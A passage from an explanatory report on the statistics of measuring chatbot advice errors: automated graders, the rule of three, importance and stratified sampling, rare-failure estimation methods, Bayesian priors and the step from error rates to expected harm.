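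Even the 8% is optimistic, because a deployer has to estimate the best weight from the expert labels. Mani and colleagues show that this estimation adds error, which can exceed the error the grader removes. For data that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation between the grader's labels and the experts' is greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000, so a moderately good grader usually passes. Rare errors are harder to correct for because a sample of 2,000 contains only about two when the rate is one in 1,000, too few to show how well the grader detects them. The grader in the last row would start to help only after about 2,400 expert labels, according to the exact formula that Mani and colleagues derive for one version of the method.

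That version splits the labels in half, sets the weight with one half and estimates the error rate with the other, then swaps the halves. Skipping the split is simpler but makes the intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, these narrower intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

### How much a grader can save

An automated grader can multiply the value of expert labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its labels and the experts'. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random sample and yes-or-no labels, unless it also uses the content of the conversations.

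They also prove that a grader can at most double the value of the expert labels if it mislabels answers at least as often as the system it is grading gets them wrong. In the table, the second grader mislabels 5.2% of answers when only 4% are wrong, and the third mislabels 1% when only 0.1% are wrong, so this limit applies to both. The first mislabels 1.4% when 4% are wrong, so it can do better. Graders therefore have to improve at least as fast as chatbots to stay useful for measuring chatbots' error rates.

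High agreement can be as misleading for an automated grader as for two human reviewers. At a 4% error rate, software that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 96% of answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) gives an example from 39,716 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as the person 68% of the time, but the correlation between their choices was only 0.18. With that correlation, using the grader would help about as much as having 3% more expert labels.

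The limit of two doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A grader with an up-to-date table of children's doses may detect almost every wrong dose, even if the chatbot, answering from memory, often gets doses wrong. Checking whether a reply overlooked a symptom is probably no easier than writing a good reply. A deployer might therefore rely more on graders for doses, tax thresholds and court deadlines, and spend more of its experts' time on diagnosis and omissions.

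Before paying for a large audit, a deployer can estimate how much an automated grader would reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many expert labels a study needs. If the grader's labels carry no information, the study needs as many expert labels as it would without a grader.

### Graders with bounded error

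A deployer rarely knows its grader's exact accuracy but may know the range it falls in. Suppose the grader flags 1.09% of answers, its sensitivity is 90%, and its specificity is between 98.9% and 99.1%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives an error rate between zero and 0.21%. If the same grader flags 4.56% of answers, the formula gives an error rate between 3.9% and 4.1%. Knowing the specificity this precisely is therefore enough to measure common errors but not rare ones.

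*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate while limiting the values that the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) can take. The method uses a small set of answers with both human and grader labels, and a much larger set with grader labels only. It calculates a plausible range for each of the two grader rates from the small set. It then searches for the combination of error rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best explains all the labels, keeping the two grader rates within their ranges. With few human labels, the ranges are wide and constrain the search only a little, but they narrow as human labels are added.

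The researchers tested the method on a small language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, and on answers from an older chatbot, some of which were unsafe. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. The method reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, including tuned prediction-powered inference. A version that also grouped the answers by the grader's confidence reduced it by about 23% on the comments and more than 30% on the chatbot's answers. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

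A 9% reduction is equivalent to about 10% more expert labels, and a 30% reduction to about 43% more. That could save a deployer real money, but the gain is smaller than the best case in the earlier table. If the true sensitivity or false-alarm rate lies outside its range, the estimate is also biased, and extra grader labels don't remove the bias. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a mistake in the false-alarm rate matters 24 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity when the error rate is 4%, and 999 times as much when it is 0.1%. A deployer with rare errors should therefore devote most of its calibration effort to sound answers, to measure how often the grader wrongly flags them.

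### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Companies face the same problem when they publish figures from real traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure distress among users, not wrong advice from ChatGPT. Its replies may be excellent or dangerous whether or not a user shows these signs.

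OpenAI explains that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An invented example shows how much an automated grader's setting can affect a published figure. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show real signs of psychosis or mania. On a strict setting, the grader catches 50 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so it flags 0.015% of messages. On a looser setting, it catches 90 and raises 1,000 false alarms, so it flags 0.109% of the same messages, about seven times as many. The looser setting is better for finding people who need help. The strict setting gives a raw share closer to the true 0.01%, but only because its misses and false alarms partly cancel out.

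OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly affect such figures, and that its estimates may change materially. The announcement gives no margin of error for the figures and no sensitivity or specificity for the system that produced them, so outsiders cannot correct them.

The announcement also reports that an update reduced substandard replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. That figure describes ChatGPT's behaviour, but only as a relative change, so the rate of substandard replies could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

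OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* comes closer to an error rate. It shows at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, 11.6% from the main version of GPT-5 and 4.8% from the version that reasons before it answers. All three models are now old. The chart does not give the accuracy of the labels, and correcting for labeling mistakes could change these rates considerably. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity produced the labels, correction would lower the 11.6% to 7.8% and the 4.8% to slightly below zero. The safety scores for the more recent GPT-5.6 do not give an overall error rate either, because OpenAI again built the tests from difficult conversations.

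### Blind spots that the chatbot and the grader share

The most serious objection to automated graders is that they may make the same mistakes as the chatbots they grade. If both learned an outdated tax allowance from the same websites, the chatbot will give the wrong figure and the grader will accept it. Such errors are the hardest for a deployer to discover because the grader doesn't flag them.

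Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes. They tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

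More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two models were both wrong 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of about 8% each, when one model is wrong, a given second model is also wrong about 60% of the time.

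The three models together provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 separate graders, so a unanimous verdict from three companies' models is much weaker evidence than it seems. Adding older and weaker models made the errors more independent but reduced the vote's accuracy from 93.3% with the three models to 91.5% with all 11. Some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since three accurate models that all reject a label are sometimes right. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between the models' errors did not depend much on how difficult the questions were for weaker models, but they could not identify its cause.

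Switching to a different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a separate type of automated judge, and found that the two made many of the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes, and more expensive versions from each company did not solve the problem. The judges may share these errors because they were trained similarly, because they all applied the instructions too literally, or because the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

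None of these studies graded advice that real users had received from a chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose work on user feedback showed that graders can overlook faults users have noticed, also tested whether the ability to fix an error is linked to the ability to detect it. A model first tried to repair errors they had planted, then chose between a corrected and an uncorrected answer from another model. It chose correctly 88% of the time on questions where it had repaired the error unaided, and 72% of the time where it had needed a hint. The model was therefore worse at judging errors it could not fix without a hint, though still much better than chance.

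### What expert labels can and cannot repair

Blind spots that the grader shares with the chatbot can distort the estimated error rate if the deployer measures the grader's accuracy on planted errors. Suppose the grader detects 90% of the errors planted in good answers but only 45% of the chatbot's own errors, because it shares many of the chatbot's misconceptions. If the true error rate is 4% and the specificity is 99%, the grader flags 2.8% of answers. Using the 90% figure in the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives an estimated error rate of 2%, half the true rate.

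Prediction-powered inference avoids this bias because experts label a random sample of the chatbot's own answers. They find errors that the grader missed, and the method uses the difference between their figures and the grader's to correct the total. A grader that misses more errors still saves fewer expert labels. With 45% sensitivity, the grader makes an estimate from 2,000 expert labels about as precise as one from 2,800 labels without the grader, compared with 6,640 at 90% sensitivity.

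As with triggers, the random sample has to include answers the grader did not flag, or the deployer learns nothing about the errors the grader missed.

Expert labels correct the overall rate, but they don't show which unread conversations contain an error. In the example with 45% sensitivity, the deployer would learn that the grader had missed about 22,000 wrong answers, but it could identify only the few dozen in its sample. To find more, it would need evidence from a different source, such as a user's objection or a pharmacist's report.

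The labels also go out of date, especially if the deployer uses the grader to improve the chatbot. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity checks a million answers before users see them, and the deployer corrects every error it flags. If the answers originally contained 40,000 errors, 4,000 remain. If the grader checked those 4,000 again and judged them the same way, it would detect none of them. A deployer that still assumed 90% sensitivity would then estimate an error rate of zero, when the true rate was 0.4%.

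Experts also miss some errors. If they consult the same AI system as the grader, or follow the same outdated guideline as the chatbot, they will accept the same wrong answers. Statistical corrections treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, so they can only adjust the grader's figure to match the experts' judgments. Experts should therefore work from primary sources, such as the current dosing guide or the text of the tax rule.

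A random sample can also miss a rare mistake that the chatbot and the grader share. If both are wrong about a drug interaction that comes up in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations contain about 100 such errors, but a random sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

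## Putting limits on rare severe errors

Severe errors can be so rare that an audit finds none. We can then use a short calculation to put an upper limit on their rate, but we can't conclude that they never happen.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a share p of all conversations contain a severe error, and experts review n conversations drawn independently at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − p of being free of severe errors, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

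(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, reminding them that complications could still happen. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards without monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

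The same limit applies to 100 chatbot sessions. The physicians who watched AMIE never had to stop any of its 100 sessions, but a system that needs stopping in three of every 100 sessions, on average, could have produced the same result.

Lower limits require more reviews. To show that severe errors affect fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a deployer would need to review 300,000 conversations and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one expert.

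A system that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true rate is half the target, 300,000 reviews will contain 1.5 severe errors on average, and the chance of finding none is 22%. Finding one severe error raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the deployer would then need 474,000 reviews to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error they read. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8n), or 3.75% for 100 sessions in which they found none. An automated grader could cheaply screen 300,000 conversations, and experts would then check only those it flagged, most of which would be false alarms. If the grader detects 90% of severe errors and the experts confirm none, the limit is 1.1 per 100,000 conversations. If it detects only 45%, the limit is 2.2 per 100,000. Measuring the grader's detection rate would require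 a set of real severe errors, which the deployer doesn't have.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) works through the same problem for self-driving cars. In the US, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

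Those miles would establish only an upper limit. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. For a chatbot that makes a severe error once in 100,000 conversations, the same precision would require reviewing 9.6 million conversations. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to test for injuries and crashes, because these are much more common than deaths. A deployer can likewise set useful limits on more frequent errors with fewer reviews.

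The number of clean reviews needed also depends on the required confidence. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the 3 in the rule of three drops to about 0.7, and 69,000 clean reviews would be enough instead of 300,000. But a system that just missed the target would then have an even chance of passing.

### Searching where the danger is

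A deployer can save work by concentrating its reviews on the riskiest topics, as in stratified sampling. Suppose it identifies 1% of its traffic as risky, such as questions about insulin doses or chest pain. It reviews 3,000 conversations from that 1% and another 3,000 from the rest.

| | Risky 1% | Other 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations reviewed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Severe errors found | 6 | 0 |
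| Rate within this part | 0.2% | Up to 0.1% |
| Contribution per 100,000 conversations overall | 2 | Up to 99 |

The search was worthwhile because it found six severe errors that engineers can study and fix. A random sample of 3,000 conversations from all traffic would include only about 30 risky ones and probably none of these errors.

The result sets only a weak limit on the overall rate, because the part of the traffic that the deployer thought was safe could add up to 99 severe errors per 100,000 conversations. The risky part adds about two, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.4. Reviewing more of the risky part would narrow that interval but would not lower the 99. To bring the limit for the other 99% of traffic down to one per 100,000, the deployer would need 297,000 reviews with no severe errors, almost as many as for the whole traffic. A simple random sample of 6,000 with no severe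 errors would have given a lower overall limit, 50 per 100,000, but the deployer would have found nothing to repair.

One severe error in the supposedly safe part would also greatly increase the estimate. Each of those 3,000 conversations represents 330 in every 990,000, so a single error would add 33 per 100,000, more than 16 times the contribution of all six errors in the risky part.

The deployer can shrink the uncertain part if it can show that, for some questions, even the worst answer would not cause serious harm. If that were true of 60% of the remaining traffic, and the deployer used the 3,000 reviews on the rest, the limit would fall from 99 to about 40 per 100,000. But the argument has to hold for the questions as users actually ask them.

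### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling is a simple case of *importance sampling*. The analyst deliberately draws cases that are likely to fail, then weights each one to undo the distortion:

failure rate ≈ average of [failure (1 or 0) × chance of the case in ordinary use ÷ chance of the case in the sample]

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a particular question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks it 500 times will probably see no dangerous replies. Suppose the tester instead alters a copy of the chatbot to give dangerous replies one time in ten, and collects 50 of them from 500 attempts. If the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those replies, each gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

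Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such altered versions by adjusting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with unsafe answers. They searched for the adjustment that gave the most stable estimates, because a version that differs too much from the original produces replies with very uneven weights. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 replies per question, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

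They also showed why testers should try the same question more than once. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

Small changes in wording also affected the estimates. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after an ordinary paraphrase. So even a precise failure rate for one wording of a question about children's medicine may not predict how well the chatbot handles the many other ways parents ask it.

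### The cross-entropy method

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, searched for the questions that a model tends to get wrong, rather than altering its answers as Angell and colleagues did. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The failures clustered heavily. On a problem about juggling balls, for example, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

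The *cross-entropy method* finds such clusters automatically:

1. Draw problems with every name and number equally likely, and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Make the values that appear in the failures more likely to come up.
3. Draw again and repeat, ten times in this study.
4. Mix in some of the original distribution, so that no problem has a zero chance of selection.
5. Estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

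When Kim and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's majority answer from 16 attempts on one type of problem, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. With four attempts, the reduction almost disappeared. For every other combination of model and problem type, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and for some it was close to nothing.

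The method works best when failures are rare and systematic. Taking a majority vote removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually gets one answer, so random slips matter too. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for single answers. The method may also do no better than uniform sampling if failures are spread widely across the questions.

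### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Another method measures failures that developers have already trained a model to avoid. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses two versions of a model, from before and after some safety training. In the paper's main example, the model writes code that compares two secret passwords. The code should use a comparison that always takes the same time, because the timing of an ordinary one can help an attacker guess the secret. Typically, neither version makes the mistake in 2,000 attempts, so direct testing can't show whether the training helped.

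ALE has three steps. *Amplify* reverses the change that training made to the model's word choices and exaggerates it, which makes the failure common. *Locate* tries different amounts of exaggeration and chooses one based on how far the model's output has shifted, without anyone labelling failures. *Estimate* labels 1,024 answers generated at that setting, of which 124 were failures in the password example. The method then uses the probabilities of the words in those failures to estimate how quickly the failures would become rarer as the exaggeration decreased, and extends that trend in a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the real model.

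Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. The estimates were within a factor of three for 37 of them. Of the other four, one was five times too high and another, a more dangerous mistake, was only 12% of the true rate.

Importance sampling did worse when the amplified model failed in different ways from the real one. In one task, none of the real model's recorded failures appeared among the amplified ones, and reweighting the amplified answers gave an estimate of about 1% of the true rate. ALE's straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. But testers can't tell in advance whether the amplified failures resemble the real ones, since checking would require the direct count they are trying to avoid.

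ALE requires the word probabilities from both versions of the model, which a company that rents its model may not have. It also works only if training changed how often the failure occurs. If a chatbot gives an outdated tax limit because it learned the wrong figure, reversing its safety training may not make that mistake more common. The evidence so far comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code that software can check.

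Other approaches estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the cases that reach each of five stages passes it, one in 100,000 passes all five, and five chances of one in ten are much easier to estimate than one chance of one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts this idea, known as multilevel splitting, to the internal activity of language models. Which method performs best in its tests depends on how the researchers count the computation used.

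### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, can be used to forecast failures among untested questions. Engineers have a similar problem when they use 50 years of flood records to plan for the worst flood in 1,000 years.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer. Most questions have a tiny chance, but a few have a much higher one. They then fit a line to the ten highest chances and extend it to a larger number of questions. The line relates the logarithm of the number of questions to −log(−log p), where p is the chance of a bad answer.

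In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a one in 10⁶ chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the forecast looks like this:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer to the worst question |
| --- | --- | --- |
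| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A deployer that tested 1,000 questions and saw no bad answers would learn that a million questions would probably include some with a serious chance of failure.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment, made from 1,000 questions, were typically off by a factor of about 20.

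An error of that size is acceptable for an early warning but not for a claim that severe errors stay below one in 100,000. The forecasts depend on only ten questions, so they can also change with the test set. They assume that future questions will come from the same distribution as the test questions.

None of these studies tested real consumer advice. Kim and colleagues used maths problems with known answers, Reichherzer and colleagues used code, and Jones and colleagues used questions written by a language model. Angell and colleagues relied on automated judges and leave estimating failure rates on realistic, innocent questions to future work.

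A deployer could still borrow the methods for narrow topics where the right answer is easy to check. It could write a question about fever medicine with blanks for the child's age and weight and the medicine's concentration, fill them in thousands of ways, and compare each answer with a dosing table. Using the cross-entropy method, it might then find that most failures involve one concentration. As with scripted test users, the failure rate in real traffic would also depend on how often parents ask about each combination.

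### What the deployer believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the review results, while a Bayesian analysis combines them with a *prior*, a statement of how likely different error rates seemed before the review. The prior usually makes little difference when reviewers find hundreds of errors, but it can determine the estimate when they find none.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a new dye for X-ray scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new dye's risk. But suppose doctors expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients gives a limit of 0.11%,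 about 16 times lower.

A common type of prior, the beta distribution, represents the analyst's belief as if it came from earlier cases. If the prior is equivalent to *a* events in *m* earlier cases, and *n* new cases then pass without an event, the average estimate of the event rate is *a* ÷ (*m* + *n*). The doctors' belief about the dye is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, so their estimate after the trial is 0.042 ÷ (28 + 167), or about 0.02%.

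For a chatbot with 3,000 clean reviews, a prior that treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an upper limit of about 100 severe errors per 100,000 conversations, the same as the rule of three. A prior equivalent to one severe error in 100,000 earlier conversations gives a limit of 2.9 per 100,000. This second limit comes almost entirely from the prior, so anyone assessing the claim should ask what justifies the assumed 100,000 conversations.

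A supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues compared several common ones and found that, with only ten clean cases, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. Many of these priors also give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious reaction to a dye.

Choosing the most cautious figure for the false-alarm rate can also mislead, because it makes a real problem look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper limit for false alarms gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while a more realistic estimate gave 5.3%. A deployer could make the same mistake if it assumed a high false-alarm rate for a grader and then ignored the grader's first warning.

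*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain level. The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose a deployer wants to be 95% confident that severe errors affect fewer than one conversation in 100,000. It already has some confidence that the rate is below one in a million. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, it would need this many clean reviews:

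| Confidence beforehand that the rate is below one in a million | Clean reviews needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

Earlier evidence can therefore save most of the work if it is strong, but none if it is weak. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A chatbot might have a fixed rule that blocks any dose above a published maximum, which would justify confidence about overdoses but not about missed heart attacks.

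### When the reviews are not independent

If a deployer draws conversations one at a time at random from a complete log, the rule of three holds for that log even if many users ask the same question. It may not hold for the log if the deployer draws conversations in groups or tests the same question repeatedly. If an assistant answers one scripted question about ibuprofen a hundred times without a severe error, the limit is 3% for that question and wording, but the test provides little evidence about any other.

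Suppose 3,000 reviewed conversations come from only 300 users, ten from each. If a user's conversations tend to be all safe or all dangerous, perhaps because of an illness the chatbot doesn't ask about, the reviews provide little more information than 300 independent ones would. The upper limit on the rate of severe errors would then be about 1% instead of 0.1%.

Engineers face this problem when they test safety software. A self-driving car makes many decisions on the same stretch of road, so one mistake can be closely related to the next. Salako and Muhammad describe independence in such data as "only approximate, at best" in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents ways to make cautious claims when test results may be related.

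Salako and Muhammad also warn about records that lack detail. A car's safety monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing information can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A deployer should therefore record the kind of error each reviewer found, the topic and the chatbot version, not just a total.

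### When the traffic or the model changes

A limit applies only to the period the sample came from. If the risky topics in the earlier example grew from 1% to 5% of traffic, they would contribute ten severe errors per 100,000 conversations instead of two, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. The deployer can calculate that effect because it has measured the error rate for those topics, but it can't do the same for questions nobody asked during the audit, such as how to take a drug released later.

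Changes to the chatbot are harder to allow for. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. A deployer that reviews 3,000 conversations a month would need more than eight years to collect 300,000. If it replaced its model every month and discarded the old results, it could not show that any version's rate of severe errors was below 100 per 100,000 conversations.

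Fixing a severe error complicates the limit because earlier reviews may no longer apply to the new version. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The records for the current design therefore contain no catastrophic failures. Suppose a deployer finds one severe error in 3,000 reviews, fixes it, and then completes another 3,000 clean reviews. The new version's limit is 100 per 100,000, based on the second 3,000 reviews alone. If the deployer argues that the versions are similar enough to combine, it has to count the error as well, and the limit is 79. It can't drop the repaired error and claim a limit of 50 from about 6,000 clean reviews.

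Evidence from before a change can sometimes still be useful. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to cases where assessors have some reason to believe that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that uses the same idea when there is little data from after the change. How much the earlier evidence helps depends on how well the assessors can support that belief, and a chatbot update that improves most answers can still make a few worse.

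Putting stored questions to both versions and comparing the answers can give direct evidence. Where the advice is the same, the experts' earlier verdict still applies, so they need to review only the answers that have changed. This works best for single questions, because in a longer conversation the user's next message responded to the old answer and may make no sense after the new one.

The deployer can also limit how many people use a new version before it has a track record. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar proposal for self-driving cars, in which the fleet starts small and grows as evidence of safe driving accumulates. If 3,000 test conversations without a severe error have set an upper limit of 100 severe errors per 100,000 conversations, a release restricted to 10,000 conversations should produce no more than about ten on average. A release to a million conversations could produce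 1,000.

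## From an error rate to expected harm

Even 1,000 severe errors might injure only a few people, because users ignore many answers and someone catches some of the others. To get from errors to injuries, a deployer needs the middle part of the chain that leads from a wrong answer to a reported harm:

expected harms = N × e × f × u × h

As before, N is the number of advice conversations, e the error rate, f the share of errors that users set out to follow, u the share of those that nobody catches, and h the share of uncaught errors that cause harm. The product of f, u and h is the probability of harm given an error. In the invented system with 40,000 errors, this probability is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.003, so three errors in 1,000 cause harm, and 120 people are harmed in total. In the system with a 1% error rate, the probability is four times as high.

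### A formula for expected loss

In their 2026 framework for automated systems, Srivastava and Sah make the same separation. They calculate the expected loss from a single decision as

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. A runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people lose the chance to step in. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. For AI advice, P(F) is the error rate and P(H | F, A) is f × u × h.

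In one of their examples, a lender's AI handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000 on average. If the AI runs with little supervision and 85% of its failures take effect, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If staff review every loan above $10,000 and only 15% of failures take effect, it loses $225,000, although the AI fails just as often. AI advice would undergo the equivalent change if an assistant filed a tax return instead of explaining how to do it. Its error rate might stay the same, but every error would take effect unless someone stopped it.

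The formula's assumptions suit lending better than advice. One assumption is that harm can't occur without a failure, which leaves out a user who has an unforeseeable allergic reaction after sound advice. Another is that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. With advice it may, because users who stop checking answers may also stop giving the details a chatbot needs to answer correctly.

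Srivastava and Sah also prove that if every failure that takes effect does harm, the probability of harm equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, which is easier to observe. In the invented system, 15% of errors take effect but only 0.3% of errors do harm, so a deployer that relied on this result would overestimate the probability of harm by a factor of fifty.

They have not yet tested the framework on data, and their main historical case shows the danger of reasoning from a single disaster. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They calculate that the firm's software deployments had a 98% chance of failure, based on that loss, an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and an automation level of 0.9. But they picked this deployment because it failed, and the calculation would give the same 98% if the firm had made a thousand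 successful deployments before it. They acknowledge that researchers need test results or companies' own records, including records of near misses, to measure P(F) properly.

### Heinrich's triangle

A fixed ratio between harmless errors and harmful ones would make all this unnecessary. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that serious harm from medication errors is so rare that a change takes a long time to detect, and that with a fixed ratio a hospital could count the far more common harmless errors instead.

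The idea goes back to a 1931 book on industrial accidents by H. W. Heinrich, who wrote that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety specialists often draw these figures as a triangle. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, one consultant questions whether Heinrich's work counts as research, and another complains that his ideas hold back efforts to prevent rare, severe accidents.

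Medical writers give ranges instead of a single ratio. Barach and Small give the same 3 to 300 near misses per adverse event as Wald and Shojania, while the Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004) gives 7 to 100. The second range comes only partly from medicine, since one of its cited sources is Heinrich's book. Both definitions of a near miss include lucky escapes, so in the invented system they would cover both the 6,000 near misses and the 5,880 no-harm events, or 11,880 in total. At 7 to 100 per adverse event, that total would imply 119 to 1,697 people harmed. At 3 to 300, it would imply 40 to 3,960.

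Even if near misses and adverse events have the same causes, as Barach and Small argue, the ratio between them changes whenever people get better or worse at catching errors. The invented system has 99 harmless events for every harmful one. In an earlier example, the ratio fell to 66 to one when users consulted pharmacists and doctors less often, although the chatbot's answers were the same.

The ratio also depends on the type of error. Suppose that 36,000 of the 40,000 errors are minor and one in 3,000 of these hurts someone. The other 4,000 concern drugs, and 27 in 1,000 of these hurt someone.

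| | Minor errors | Drug errors | Error rate | People harmed |
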